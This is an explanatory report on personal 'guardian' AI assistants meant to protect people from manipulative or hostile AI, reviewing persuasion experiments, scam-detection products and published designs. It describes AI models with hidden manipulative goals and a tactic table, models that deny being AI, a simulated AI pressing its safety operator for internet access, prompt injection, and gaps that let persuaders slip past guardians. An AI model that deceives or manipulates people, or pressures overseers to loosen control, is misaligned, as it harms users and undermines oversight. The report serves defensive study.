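# Personal AI Advisors as Protection Against Manipulation by Hostile AI

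## What is a guardian assistant, and what is it meant to prevent?

A guardian assistant, or guardian, is an AI assistant that works for one user and filters, checks or comments on what reaches that person in order to protect them from manipulation. It is built on a language model, a computer program that has learned to produce fluent text by training on very large amounts of text. Developers turn a language model into an assistant by training it further to follow instructions and hold a conversation, and they often give it access to tools such as a mailbox or a web browser.

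Attackers can use the same technology. A persuader is an AI system that tries to change what a person believes or does, and a hostile persuader hides a goal that is against the person's interests. Persuasion is not wrong in itself. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) follows a common distinction between rational persuasion, which gives people reasons and evidence they can assess, and manipulation, which misleads them or exploits weaknesses in their judgement. A guardian is meant to stop manipulation and let rational persuasion through, although researchers disagree about where one ends and the other begins.

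AI companies try to prevent misuse by training their models to refuse harmful requests and to say that they are AI. These safeguards are weak when the attacker writes the model's instructions. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, a study of AI in romance fraud, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) told three leading models of the time to keep up a human persona. They then asked each model in five different ways, twenty times each, whether it was an AI, and none of the answers disclosed that it was. A guardian assistant works on the recipient's side, so it does not depend on the goodwill of whoever runs the manipulative AI.

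### Three jobs

A guardian assistant's simplest job is to filter what arrives, marking some of it or keeping it from the user. Spam filters have done this for years. Google's *Android Security* describes how the texting app Google Messages checks a sender's reputation and a message's content, and moves known spam to a separate folder.

Checking means testing a claim against something other than the message itself, for example by looking at the account to see whether there really is a suspicious charge, or at a shipping firm's staff list to see whether it includes the man who says he works there. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) mentions an early prototype that fact-checks live speech and passes the result to its wearer through discreet touch signals.

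Before a decision, the guardian counsels the user by setting out the options, asking what they want from the choice and pointing out what they may later regret. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2026), a research note on AI tools for better decisions, outlines an assistant that talks briefly with the user, searches their mail for context and then writes a short summary of the main options and their tradeoffs.

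A filter can often work from the message and the sender alone, while checking requires outside sources. Counselling is probably the most useful of these services against a patient manipulator, but it also requires the most private information about the user's plans, relationships and obligations.

### Where a guardian sits

A guardian inside the chat window can read the conversation as it happens. Poonsiriwong and colleagues built one as a browser tool that reads a user's exchange with a chatbot turn by turn and raises alerts through an animated dog. They kept it separate from the chatbot so that the chatbot would not have to evaluate itself. Meta (2026) has begun a limited test of a similar feature, Scam Alert, in WhatsApp. WhatsApp uses end-to-end encryption, so only the devices of the people talking can read the messages. Scam Alert therefore runs on the user's phone and sends no message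 content away for analysis. A guardian in the chat window cannot see anything outside it, such as a phone call an hour earlier or the real identity of the person typing. If the other party is an AI, the guardian cannot read its private reasoning either. Wachowiak and colleagues tested a guardian they call a warden, which reads every message in the conversation but none of the notes that the other model writes to itself before it answers.

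A guardian that runs on a phone can cover several channels at once. Google's Scam Detection alerts the user during a call if the caller's speech follows patterns common in fraud, and another version does the same for text messages. Android Authority reports that Google has extended the alerts to notifications from other companies' chat apps, including WhatsApp and Signal. A notification normally contains only the incoming message, so a guardian that relies on notifications has at best half of the conversation. But it can connect events across apps, which a guardian in a single app can't do. Google's *Android expands pilot for in-call scam protection for financial apps* describes scammers who talk people into sharing their screen during a call. A call or screen-sharing alone is not alarming, but the combination is when a banking app is open.

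A guardian in the mail system can see the sender's address, earlier correspondence, attachments and outgoing mail. Outgoing mail matters because the harmful step is often something the user sends. Forethought suggests an add-on for Gmail or Outlook that flags a risky email before it goes out and offers to delay it or bring in a second reader. A guardian in the mail system can't see private chats on the user's phone.

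Some users now have an AI agent negotiate, buy or file things on their behalf, and that agent may deal with other agents. A guardian can watch the whole exchange, but there may be no person present to read its warnings, so much depends on what the user's agent does with them. Wachowiak and colleagues simulated this arrangement by having the warden send its private notes to an AI agent instead of a human.

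A guardian assistant needs more access to the user's data to protect against more kinds of manipulation. One that monitors mail, chats, calls and documents together would miss less than one with narrower access, but an attacker who took control of it would also gain more.

### Advisory and blocking guardians

An advisory guardian can warn the user but cannot block or alter messages. The warden is purely advisory. After each message from the other side, it either does nothing or sends the user a private note of two or three sentences, with a risk level and one concrete suggestion. In one test, a coding assistant asked for access to a user's entire home directory. The warden sent the user a note explaining that a simple website project did not need that access, and left the decision to the user.

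A blocking guardian can withhold, delay or rewrite messages before the user sees them. Many products both block and warn. Google Messages moves known spam out of sight but only warns about suspicious conversations with unknown senders. This division makes sense because a mistaken warning causes a moment of doubt, while a mistaken block can make the user miss a job offer or a message from a relative, and they may never learn that it existed. However, a warning leaves the decision to the user, who can decide badly. Forethought proposes a finer range of responses, from silence to a small visual cue, a gentle question and an explicit warning, with the option of alerting a trusted third party.

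### Who the attackers are

Criminals already use AI in this way. SecurityWeek's *3 Charged in Scheme to Use AI to Impersonate CEOs and Attorneys* (2026) reports the indictment of three people whom prosecutors accuse of stealing about $129 million by using AI to pose as executives and lawyers, often when contacting companies' accounting departments. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI banned the ChatGPT accounts of a scam operation in Cambodia that had used the chatbot for romance fraud and fake investments. Most of this is still people using AI as a tool. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 34 insiders from scam compounds about AI between late 2024 and 2025. All of them reported using ChatGPT daily, mainly to polish, translate and draft messages, but the researchers heard of no scam that AI ran from beginning to end. Insiders said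 this was mainly because trafficked workers were cheaper.

A company can also be the attacker, usually while acting within the law. It may tune a shopping assistant to favour its own or a sponsor's products without clearly saying so. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite an experiment with sponsored recommendations in which fewer than one in four shoppers noticed the steering. A state could use similar methods on voters or on officials who hold secrets.

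The third kind of attacker is a misaligned AI, a system that pursues goals its makers and users did not intend, with no human directing the attack. Such a system might well need people. They could supply money, a password or an internet connection, vote against a law that would restrict it, or carry out physical tasks. In one scenario simulated by Wachowiak and colleagues, an AI in a sealed-off computing environment tries to talk its safety operator into granting it unrestricted internet access. The researchers instructed the model to pursue this goal, so the simulation measures how well a model can pursue such a goal, not how often a model would acquire one by itself.

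These attackers may look the same to the person reading their messages, but they differ in their relation to the guardian. A criminal normally has no part in building it, whereas a company may have built it and a state may be able to give its maker orders. A guardian that runs on the same underlying model as a misaligned persuader might share that persuader's goals.

### Three weeks with Daniel

Ruth, a fictional office worker, handles invoices for a freight company. One Monday an AI persuader texts her from an unknown number, pretending to have texted her by mistake. It apologises, jokes about the mistake and introduces itself as a man named Daniel. From the first message, its goal is to get Ruth's password to the company's payment system.

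During the first week, Daniel asks Ruth the usual small questions: where she lives, what her job is, when she finishes work. He then suggests moving to another chat app for privacy. In the second week, he writes every morning and evening. He says he works in finance too and has a manager much like hers. Ruth asks once, half joking, whether he is a bot. He says he is typing between meetings, and she lets it go. He sends her a spreadsheet template he has made, which saves her an hour. In the third week, her month-end accounts will not balance. Daniel offers to run them through a tool he uses at work but says he would need her login for ten minutes, and Ruth sends it.

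The early steps follow the practice that Gressel and colleagues documented in scam compounds, where workers open with a "wrong number" text, collect personal details and move promising targets to encrypted apps. The researchers also tested the trust-building stage by having 22 volunteers chat for seven days with two partners, one of them secretly an AI. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteers to install a harmless app. The AI succeeded with 46% and the human partners with 18%. The sample is small, the AI and the humans recommended different apps, and installing an app is a much smaller step than giving up a password. Still, one volunteer who asked her partner about AI accepted almost the same excuse that Ruth did.

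In a second version of the story, Ruth has an advisory guardian on her phone and in her work email. The first text is harmless in itself, so the guardian only marks the number as unknown. When Daniel suggests moving to another app, it notes that fraudsters often do this early. In the second week it checks what he has told her and finds no trace of him at the firm he named. When he asks for the login, the guardian reminds her that she has never met him and that the payment system is not hers to share. It adds that her company's IT desk can help with the accounts today, and Ruth rings them.

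The last message is the easiest to catch, since a request for a password is suspicious from almost anyone. But it comes when Ruth trusts Daniel most and would be most likely to resist a warning. The guardian could warn her earlier, but it would have less evidence.

### Four points of failure

The guardian may not see the message. Daniel's move to another app could take the conversation out of its view, and current products have another gap that a slow attacker can exploit. Scam Alert examines only messages from people who are not in the user's contacts, and it never flags a chat again once the user marks it as trusted. Google's call protection never runs on calls with saved contacts, according to Google's *Staying One Step Ahead*. These limits protect privacy and spare users many false warnings about honest people, but by the third week Ruth has surely saved Daniel's number. The call feature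 is also off by default and, according to Google's *Use Scam Detection*, available only on certain phones and in certain countries.

A guardian assistant may see a manipulative message and not recognise it as manipulation. Gressel and colleagues ran three widely used content filters over 250 artificial romance-scam dialogues, each covering seven days of friendly conversation before any request for money. Every flag the filters raised was for the wrong reason; one filter mistook an affectionate joke for harassment. The test is harsh, since two of the filters look for abusive language and none of them is a guardian. But the third, Meta's Llama Guard 3, flagged 97.6% of the dialogues in which a scammer made threats about unpaid tax, so the romance scams were hard to detect largely because their approach was slow and friendly. Gressel and colleagues recommend judging how a whole conversation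 develops, for example whether intimacy grows quickly and the talk then turns to money. Google now uses a larger model on some phones to look for such patterns.

Ruth may not believe the warning, or may believe it and send the password anyway. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a study of an interface that exposes manipulative tactics, notes that a user can recognise an agent as manipulative and still follow its advice, and that repeated warnings may lose their effect. False alarms would make this worse. In the experiments by Wachowiak and colleagues, the warden sometimes mistook an honest adviser's recommendation for an attempt at steering, and a user who has dismissed several such notes has some reason to dismiss the next. Warnings do work on some people. In one case chosen by Google, which sells the phone, an IT professional was on a call with a supposed bank employee when an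 alert appeared. He hung up and found no fraudulent charge in his banking app.

Finally, the guardian may not be loyal. Someone may have hacked it, its owner may profit from Ruth's choices, or it may be misaligned itself. Forethought uses the term "fallen angels" for assistants that closely resemble the ones it proposes but constrain or manipulate people. Meta guards against one form of this danger by recording every version of the Scam Alert model in a public log before release, so that nobody can secretly send a doctored version to a single user. It also publishes the model so that outside researchers can examine it, which is feasible because the model is small and does one thing. A general assistant that reads Ruth's mail and advises her on her decisions would be far harder to examine. If a disloyal one told her that Daniel was genuine, she would be worse off than with no guardian, because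 she would think a second opinion had confirmed it.

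## How strongly can AI systems sway people?

Experiments so far show that AI models can shift people's opinions and some of their small decisions in a single text conversation, and can do so better than skilled humans. The shifts in opinion mostly fade within months, and they were close to zero in an eight-week trial of covert persuasion in everyday use. These results don't show that an AI can talk a sensible person into something she would normally refuse, which the story of Ruth and Daniel assumes.

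Researchers use "persuasion" to mean three different things. An opinion shift is a change in a person's numerical rating of how much they agree with a statement. A changed decision is an action, such as signing, paying or choosing a product, that the person would not otherwise have taken. A lasting effect is the part of either change that remains when researchers check again weeks or months later. Ruth's employer would care mainly about the decision, because a password takes seconds to send and regretting it later does not help.

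### Opinions

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments, which involved 76,977 adults in Britain. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted for about nine minutes with one of 19 language models, and rated the statement again. The researchers told the model which side to argue. In the average set-up, participants moved 9.4 points further towards the model's side than people who had no persuasive conversation. Conversations were 41 to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word written message from the same model. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by about 16 points, or 26.5 points if they initially disagreed.

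Much of the difference in persuasiveness came from the amount of information supplied. Supplying facts and evidence was the most effective of eight styles of persuasion and moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a bare instruction to be persuasive. Framing the argument in moral terms that suited the listener did worse than the bare instruction.

Asking for facts also made the most persuasive models less accurate. For a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate when the researchers asked for facts and 78% when they did not. But falsehood does not seem to make models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, one of the researchers, says in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*.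 Accuracy more likely falls because a model pressed for more claims runs short of accurate ones.

GPT-4o produced roughly 25 claims in nine minutes. A stream of facts like this looks like rational persuasion, but hardly anyone can assess that many claims so quickly. A guardian could check them faster and would find errors to report. But if a persuader chose only true facts favouring one side, the guardian would find nothing false.

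AI can also change people's opinions about political candidates. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues randomly assigned people to talk with an AI that argued for one of the two leading candidates in a national election in the United States, Canada or Poland. The effects on candidate preference were larger than those usually found for video advertisements. Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so the effects may differ in a real campaign.

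AI models also outdo trained persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with ordinary people hired through an online survey platform, professional fundraisers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the models moved them by 4.6 points more. The debaters still lost after practising against the AI and studying its methods. The gap closed only when the researchers made the models write as briefly and slowly as a debater, so the models' advantage probably came from writing more and faster. The people being persuaded were poor judges of accuracy, since whether they felt their partner had lied had almost no relation to the share of false claims in the conversation.

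### Decisions

An AI that is good at changing minds is not necessarily good at changing behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults in which models urged people to sign one of eight real petitions. A signature counted only if the participant went to a separate website and entered their name and email address. The conversations raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

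However, the models and instructions that shifted opinions most were not the ones that gained the most signatures, and the researchers found no correlation between the two effects. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the least effective of eight ways to gain signatures. The effect on signing was also concentrated among people who already supported the cause. So a hostile persuader may not need to change what its target believes, as with Ruth, who already liked Daniel and wanted her accounts to balance.

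AI can also persuade people to give away small amounts of money. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with a chat about another topic, a conversation with an AI raised the average donation by 21 pence. Professional fundraisers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the charity raised it by 7 pence.

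*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested an AI that recommended products, some of them sponsored. When the AI could promote the sponsored products however it liked, about 61% of participants chose one. With a "Sponsored" label and an advance warning, 55.5% still did, a difference that could be due to chance. This is a bad sign for any guardian that relies on telling people they are hearing a sales pitch. When the researchers instructed the AI to conceal its intent, the figure fell to 40.7%, so hiding a motive seems to make a persuader less effective.

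### Hidden goals

In two studies from 2026, researchers gave the AI a secret aim. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes the tests behind the manipulation results that Google DeepMind published with its Gemini 3 Pro model. In these tests, 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India considered a public policy, an investment or a health supplement. One group discussed it with a model that had a covert goal and instructions to use tactics such as guilt, fear and false urgency. A second group used a model with the same kind of goal, but the researchers did not instruct it to use those tactics and told it not to deceive. A third group read a set of cards with one-sided information.

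The model was most effective on investments. Participants split an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one. Among those who at first preferred the fund the model argued against, 65% switched after talking to the model when it had manipulative instructions, compared with 35% of those who read the cards. Participants could then stake a small real bonus on their choice, and 62% did so after the conversation, compared with 52% after the cards. On public policy, the model changed more minds than the cards and raised willingness to sign a petition from 34% to 40%, but had no clear effect on donations. On health, it had no clear effect on behaviour. These comparisons probably understate the model's total influence, because the cards were persuasive too.

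In the policy conversations, instructing the model to manipulate people raised the share of its replies containing a manipulative tactic from 9% to 30%, but it changed about as many minds without those instructions as with them. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in belief, perhaps because they put people off or because the model used them when someone was already resisting. Either way, a guardian that looks for manipulative tactics could miss much of the influence that changes people's minds.

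In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026), 1,035 participants asked GPT-4o for advice on everyday problems such as loneliness, overwork, investing, or whether to trust companies with their data. For some participants, the model had a hidden harmful goal, such as making them more dependent on it. For others, it had a hidden goal meant to benefit them, or no hidden goal. Before each reply, the manipulative versions received three tactics drawn at random, one from each family in the table, and could use one or none.

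| Family | Tactics |
|---|---|
| Emotion | Fear; guilt; shame; flattery; anger; hope; pity, often through one person's vivid story; gaslighting, which makes people doubt their own judgement |
| Attention | Presenting one option as the default; describing the same outcome as a gain or a loss; scarcity; a small request that prepares a larger one |
| Social pressure | Fear of what peers will think; authority; popularity; group loyalty; association with admired people |

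The odds that a participant moved towards the harmful belief were about twice as high when the model had a harmful goal. Participants' ratings changed by 15.7 points on average, but this figure counts movement in both directions and includes people who talked to a neutral assistant, so it does not measure the effect of manipulation. Shen and colleagues also ran existing automated tests for manipulative language on the conversations. Almost none of the scores were related to how far people's beliefs had moved.

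### Does tailoring help?

Many people fear that an AI will work out what kind of person they are and choose its arguments to match. The evidence that this tailoring works is mixed. Akbulut and colleagues cite an experiment in which messages tailored to a reader's psychological profile persuaded better than untailored ones. In the debates Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) describe in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, the model sometimes received personal data about its opponent. With that data it beat human debaters in roughly two-thirds of trials, according to the summary in *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025).

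In contrast, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tried three ways of giving models a participant's views and personal details, which together added only 0.43 points to the opinion shift. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

The studies disagree partly because they compare different things. An AI with personal data can be more persuasive than a human simply because it argues well, whereas the British experiments compared AI with AI. Untailored messages from a good model are already persuasive, so tailoring has less to add. There is also little evidence. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) found only one study, among those it reviewed, that explicitly personalised its messages.

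The tailoring in these studies was also shallower than Daniel's. The models typically knew someone's age, politics or personality scores and used them to argue about a public issue, whereas Daniel knows that Ruth's accounts will not balance tonight. Choosing the moment and the favour may matter far more than choosing the argument, but none of these experiments tested that.

### How long does it last?

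Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that 36 to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained a month after the first British experiment. In the election experiments, about a third remained after more than a month, according to a summary of *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*. The effects shrink further over longer periods. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted their participants again after five to ten months, an initial shift of 12.9 points had shrunk to 1.9. When they offered the donors a new £1 about four and a half months later, they detected no effect on how much people gave.

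The fading of persuasive effects protects people only if they have time to reconsider before they act. An opinion formed in spring may weaken before an autumn election, but fading doesn't help someone who has already been persuaded to send money. A persuader that stays in contact with people can also renew its influence before asking them to act.

### How far could it go?

Sceptics can point to *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), a field experiment. The researchers built a general-purpose assistant and recruited 3,160 American voters who had used it for four weeks. For some of them, the researchers then secretly instructed it to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Eight weeks of this shifted opinions by 0.034 standard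 deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. A single open conversation shifted another group's opinions by 0.36, about ten times as much. The researchers estimate that these shifts would equal 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively, in a yes-or-no vote.

The assistant had few chances to bring up the policy. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested questions, 40% of users never had a conversation that mentioned it. But this explains only part of the gap, because dividing the effect by the share of users who did have such a conversation gives less than 0.06. The mentions were also brief and came at most once per session, because pressing harder would have aroused suspicion. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company would have to persuade openly to have much effect, which regulators and customers could more easily resist.

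Most experiments pay people to sit through an argument that they could ignore in daily life. People also resist sources they distrust. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that the AI was less persuasive when participants saw it as politically biased. Both inattention and distrust make a message from a stranger less persuasive.

A hostile AI may, however, become familiar to the people it tries to persuade. Velez and colleagues acknowledge that familiarity and repeated contact could make real assistants more persuasive than those in short experiments. Their own trial included both and found no sign that the effect grew from week to week, which counts against the strongest fears. Still, its users encountered the topic in only two or three conversations on average, and their trust in the assistant rose only slightly. After the week-long friendships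 described earlier, more people installed an app for an AI than for a human, which suggests that a closer relationship can make an AI more persuasive. *Talk2AI* (2026) provides further data on repeated contact, from 770 Italians who took part in four rounds of persuasive conversations.

Small effects also matter more when messages cost little to send. A 1-point change in average opinion may be harmless, but a criminal needs only a few people to act. If an AI wrote to 100,000 people and one in a thousand sent money, there would be 100 victims, and an experiment with 1,000 participants could easily miss an effect of that size. Daniel also has an advantage over the covert assistant, because he can steer the conversation wherever he wants.

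The hardest part of the dispute to settle is how persuasive stronger models will be. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added about 1.6 points of persuasion. If that trend holds, a hundredfold increase would add only about 3 points, and larger models alone will not produce irresistible persuaders. How a model is trained can matter more than its size, since two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size differed by 3.5 points. The researchers also improved a small, freely available model by having a second model pick the most promising of at least 12 possible replies at each turn. This raised its effect from about 6 points to 9, enough to match one of the GPT-4o versions. A criminal could run such a system without any AI company's safeguards.

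No experiment has tested the kind of superhuman persuader that worries people most, one far better than any human at influencing what people do. Models have beaten champion debaters, but only in short text conversations about politics. Researchers also cannot ethically try to persuade participants to hand over their savings or their employer's passwords. Nobody knows how people would respond to a much stronger system that had months to pursue a serious goal.

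## Who has proposed guardians, and how would they work?

Software that handles a person's messages appeared about three decades before AI that can out-argue a champion debater. Its first developers wanted to save users time. Protection against manipulation became a goal later, when researchers noticed that an AI that faithfully does what its user wants can't protect them from someone who changes what they want. A guardian therefore needs some standard other than the user's latest wish, and published designs use different standards.

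### Assistants for an overloaded inbox

Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at MIT, argued for personal software agents in a 1994 article, "Agents that Reduce Work and Information Overload". She complained that users of ordinary software had to start every task and monitor every event themselves, according to lecture notes from Brandeis University that quote her. She wanted the computer to become "an intelligent, active and personalized collaborator", according to an extract published by Elon University.

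By then she had working prototypes. *Learning Interface Agents* (Maes and Kozierok, 1993) describes a mail agent that started with almost no knowledge and learned by watching its user. Each time the user dealt with a message, the agent stored what the user did along with the message's features, such as the sender, the recipients and the words in the subject line. When a new message arrived, the agent found the most similar stored cases, for example the closest five, and predicted the action that best fitted them. It gave more weight to features that had predicted the user's behaviour well. If the user always filed one colleague's messages in the same folder, for example, the sender's name would get a high weight.

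The agent also calculated how confident it was. Its confidence was high when it had several close cases and the user had done the same thing in all of them. The agent suggested an action if its confidence was above the "tell-me" threshold. If its confidence was above the higher "do-it" threshold, it acted without asking and recorded the action in a report the user could inspect. Users set both thresholds separately for each kind of action, so they could demand more confidence before the agent did anything hard to undo. A modern guardian could use the same rule to decide when to warn and when to block.

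Maes and Kozierok expected people to feel a loss of control if an agent was highly capable from the first day. Their own agent improved slowly, which gave users time to learn how it made decisions, and it could justify a suggestion by pointing to earlier cases. Maes later let agents share what they had learned because, she said in a 1995 interview quoted by Elon University, they were all learning the same things separately. Guardians that shared in this way could also warn other users about a trick tried on one of them.

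But the mail agent treats its user's habits as correct. If Ruth answered Daniel within a minute every morning, the agent would learn to put his messages at the top of her inbox.

In the 2010s, the sociologist Amitai Etzioni and his son Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher, used the term "AI guardians" for programs that supervise other AI programs. They worried that a system that keeps learning after its release, such as a self-driving car, could stray from the law or its programmers' guidelines. A guardian would detect this and correct the system. Personal guardians differ in that they monitor what reaches a person rather than how a machine behaves, but both kinds are based on the idea that people need AI to keep up with AI.

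### When the user's wishes are the target

In "The strategy-stealing assumption" (2019), AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano explained why obedient AI might not be enough. Suppose misaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control the rest, with the help of AI that does what they want. If the misaligned AI finds a clever way to gain influence, such as a profitable investment, the humans' AI can copy it on a much larger scale. The humans should then keep roughly their 99% share of influence over the future. The name comes from game theory, where a strategy-stealing argument shows that the second player cannot have a winning strategy because the first player could use it instead.

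Christiano thinks this reasoning could fail in several ways, one of which is persuasion. Even if an attacker can't hack or outspend an AI that does "whatever Paul wants", it can persuade Paul to want something else, and his AI will then work just as hard for the new goal. Copying the attacker's strategy may not restore the balance, because some values may be easier to talk people into than others. And if the attacker is a misaligned AI with a fixed goal, there is no person anyone could persuade in order to change that goal.

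By the end of the third week, for example, Ruth wants to send Daniel her login, and an assistant that did whatever she wanted would find it and send it. To protect her, a guardian has to rely on something other than her present wishes, such as her employer's rules, the facts about Daniel, what she wanted three weeks ago or what she would want after a night's sleep. People disagree about how far an AI should look past its user's present wishes, and Christiano has debated the question at length with the researcher Wei Dai.

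### Filters as one response among four

Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher, discussed personal filters as a defence a year before the release of ChatGPT. Barnes (2021), in *Risks from AI persuasion*, lists four ways to limit the damage from persuasive AI:

- Developers could avoid building very persuasive systems, or people could spend less time with them.
- Society could learn to recognise manipulative systems and ban or label them.
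- Individuals could use AI filters that distinguish manipulative content from useful information.
- People could get other help, such as training in critical thinking or a way to verify that they are talking to a human.

Barnes was most hopeful about labels and filters. She thought restraint would be hard because so many people were excited about powerful AI, and that critical thinking was unlikely to keep pace with better persuaders.

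She argues that developers need to build filters, and the public needs to adopt and trust them, before persuasion becomes very strong. Once persuasive systems are everywhere, the people who control them could take over any scheme for certifying which AI is truthful, but someone who already uses an accurate filter would still have protection.

A persuader is easier to train than a truthful adviser. A company can pay people to chat with a model and then ask them whether it changed their minds. Barnes calculated that $100 million would buy 30 million ten-minute conversations at $20 an hour. Training a model to give correct explanations requires experts who can tell whether an explanation is right. Barnes concluded that protection against manipulative systems, including her filter, very probably depends on progress in alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

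Barnes also saw that an assistant could become the manipulator. In one of her scenarios, an assistant is reliable on everyday matters that its user can check, so the user also trusts it on matters they can't check. The user reads the news in its summaries and finds it hard to switch to another product. Even if nobody intends harm, an assistant trained on customer feedback may learn to offer good arguments for what the user already believes and weak versions of the other side. Barnes gave a 30% chance that an assistant with this much influence would be possible well before AI could carry out long-term plans, though she described her figures as "very made-up".

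Some of her filters would go beyond warnings and act as strong blocking guardians. She suggested a browser extension, or software for augmented-reality glasses, that would edit text and video to keep the ideas but remove the charisma, for instance by substituting less attractive actors. In her optimistic scenario, most people use an extension that hides advertisements and anything not from a certified human or a certified truthful AI. A user who never sees the original cannot tell whether the filter removed only the charisma or also part of the argument.

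In his essay "My techno-optimism" (2023), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argued more broadly for speeding up technologies that help defenders more than attackers, including tools for working out what is true. One of his examples is Community Notes, which lets users of the social network X add context to posts. A note appears publicly only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it as helpful. Buterin likes this approach partly because no central authority decides what is false. But it works only on public posts, because other readers can't see or correct what a persuader says in a private chat.

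### Forethought's guardian angel

Forethought's design would run in the background across a person's email, chats, documents and phone. Forethought describes three stages.

The guardian angel first collects context, including recent keystrokes and messages, document changes, the recipients of a message and the user's relationship with them, the user's commitments, and how busy their calendar is. As much of this as possible stays on the user's device.

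It then runs two groups of detectors. One looks for common mistakes, including legal, financial, privacy and personal ones. The other looks for signs that the user is tired, hurried or upset and may not be in a good state to decide.

Finally, it chooses a response based on how serious the problem seems. Along with a warning, it can offer one-click alternatives, such as a rewritten message.

Most of these detectors examine the user, which is useful when the attacker's messages look as innocent as Daniel's offer to help with the accounts. The guardian angel could still detect that Ruth is about to send a password to someone she has never met, and that she is tired and under pressure at the end of the month. But a persuader who slowly changed her political views would give these detectors little evidence, because she might never do anything that looked like a mistake.

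Forethought wants the system to favour what the user will endorse later over what they want on impulse, and to compare their actions with values they have stated. This partly answers Christiano's problem, because an attacker who puts Ruth in a panic tonight does not change the values she stated last month. But an attacker who has a year might change both her values and her later judgement. People who join a cult, for example, may endorse the decision for a long time.

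Forethought thinks no part of the design is clearly out of reach, but presents it as a rough sketch and reports no tests. Building it would be a major software project, and the models could be expensive to run. People would also leave it on only if it were very reliable, since an unreliable one would just annoy them.

### Tools that judge claims and speakers

Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) groups the guardian angel with other personal tools for making decisions. A separate group of tools would help everyone work out what to trust, and two of those tools could also be part of a guardian.

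The first is rhetoric highlighting, which marks misleading passages as someone reads. As Forethought describes it, the software would split a text into its stated and implied claims and retrieve the relevant passages from any works it cites. Trained detectors would check for faults such as loaded language, selective quotation and misused statistics. The software would assess how much each fault matters and highlight only those worth the reader's attention, each with a one-line explanation. Writers could run the same check on their own drafts.

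Forethought made a rough calculation of the cost for a person who reads 30 pages in an hour, at 20 sentences a page, or 600 sentences in total. If the software consults a language model five times per sentence and each consultation uses 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), that hour would take 3 million tokens. At late-2025 prices, this would cost at least $1 and possibly hundreds of dollars, depending on the model. Thousands of readers could share the cost for a newspaper article. A private message has only one reader, but private messages are short. Fifty sentences a day from Daniel would cost about a twelfth as much as that hour of reading.

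The second tool, reliability tracking, would rate how reliable a speaker has been. It would collect someone's past public statements and sort a sample of them into factual claims, predictions and promises. A language model would check the factual claims against primary sources, the predictions against what happened, and the promises against what the person did. The user would see a separate rating for each type, and perhaps a note that the person is reliable on one subject but overpromises on another. Forethought estimates that assessing one person would cost anywhere from cents to hundreds of dollars.

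Such ratings would help most against people and companies with a reputation to protect. Forethought expects its tools for judging information to do most of their good by deterring public figures from misleading people. A criminal can abandon a name with bad ratings and invent another. Daniel would have no public record, though its absence could be a useful warning about a man who claims to have a long career in finance.

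Forethought also proposes a "flip test" of an AI's loyalty, in which researchers give a model two versions of a scenario that differ only in which organisation, ideology or client holds a certain position. If the model consistently judges the position more kindly when its own maker holds it, the model is biased. A buyer could use published results to choose a guardian. But the test can find only the biases that researchers think to look for, and a model that recognised the test could behave well until it was over.

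### Gwern's copy of the user

*Guardian Angels* (2025, revised mid-2026), by the essayist Gwern Branwen, proposes the most ambitious design: a model that imitates a single person's personality, values and preferences. The model would do much of that person's work, manage other AI agents and screen every incoming message for attacks.

Gwern got the idea partly from being unable to reach his great-aunt by phone. Her voicemail was always full, and he learned that she kept it that way deliberately. She no longer trusted herself to recognise scams, so her daughter screened her calls. Gwern asked himself why he should expect to do any better against AI in a few years.

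Gwern argues that many weaknesses of current chatbots come from having to serve everybody. Developers train a chatbot and then freeze its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. After that, its only information about its user is the text it is given. This makes it vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text where an AI assistant will read it and the assistant treats that text as an instruction. The chatbot has little basis for refusing, because almost any instruction would be reasonable from some user in some situation. Corrections also don't last, because they don't change the weights.

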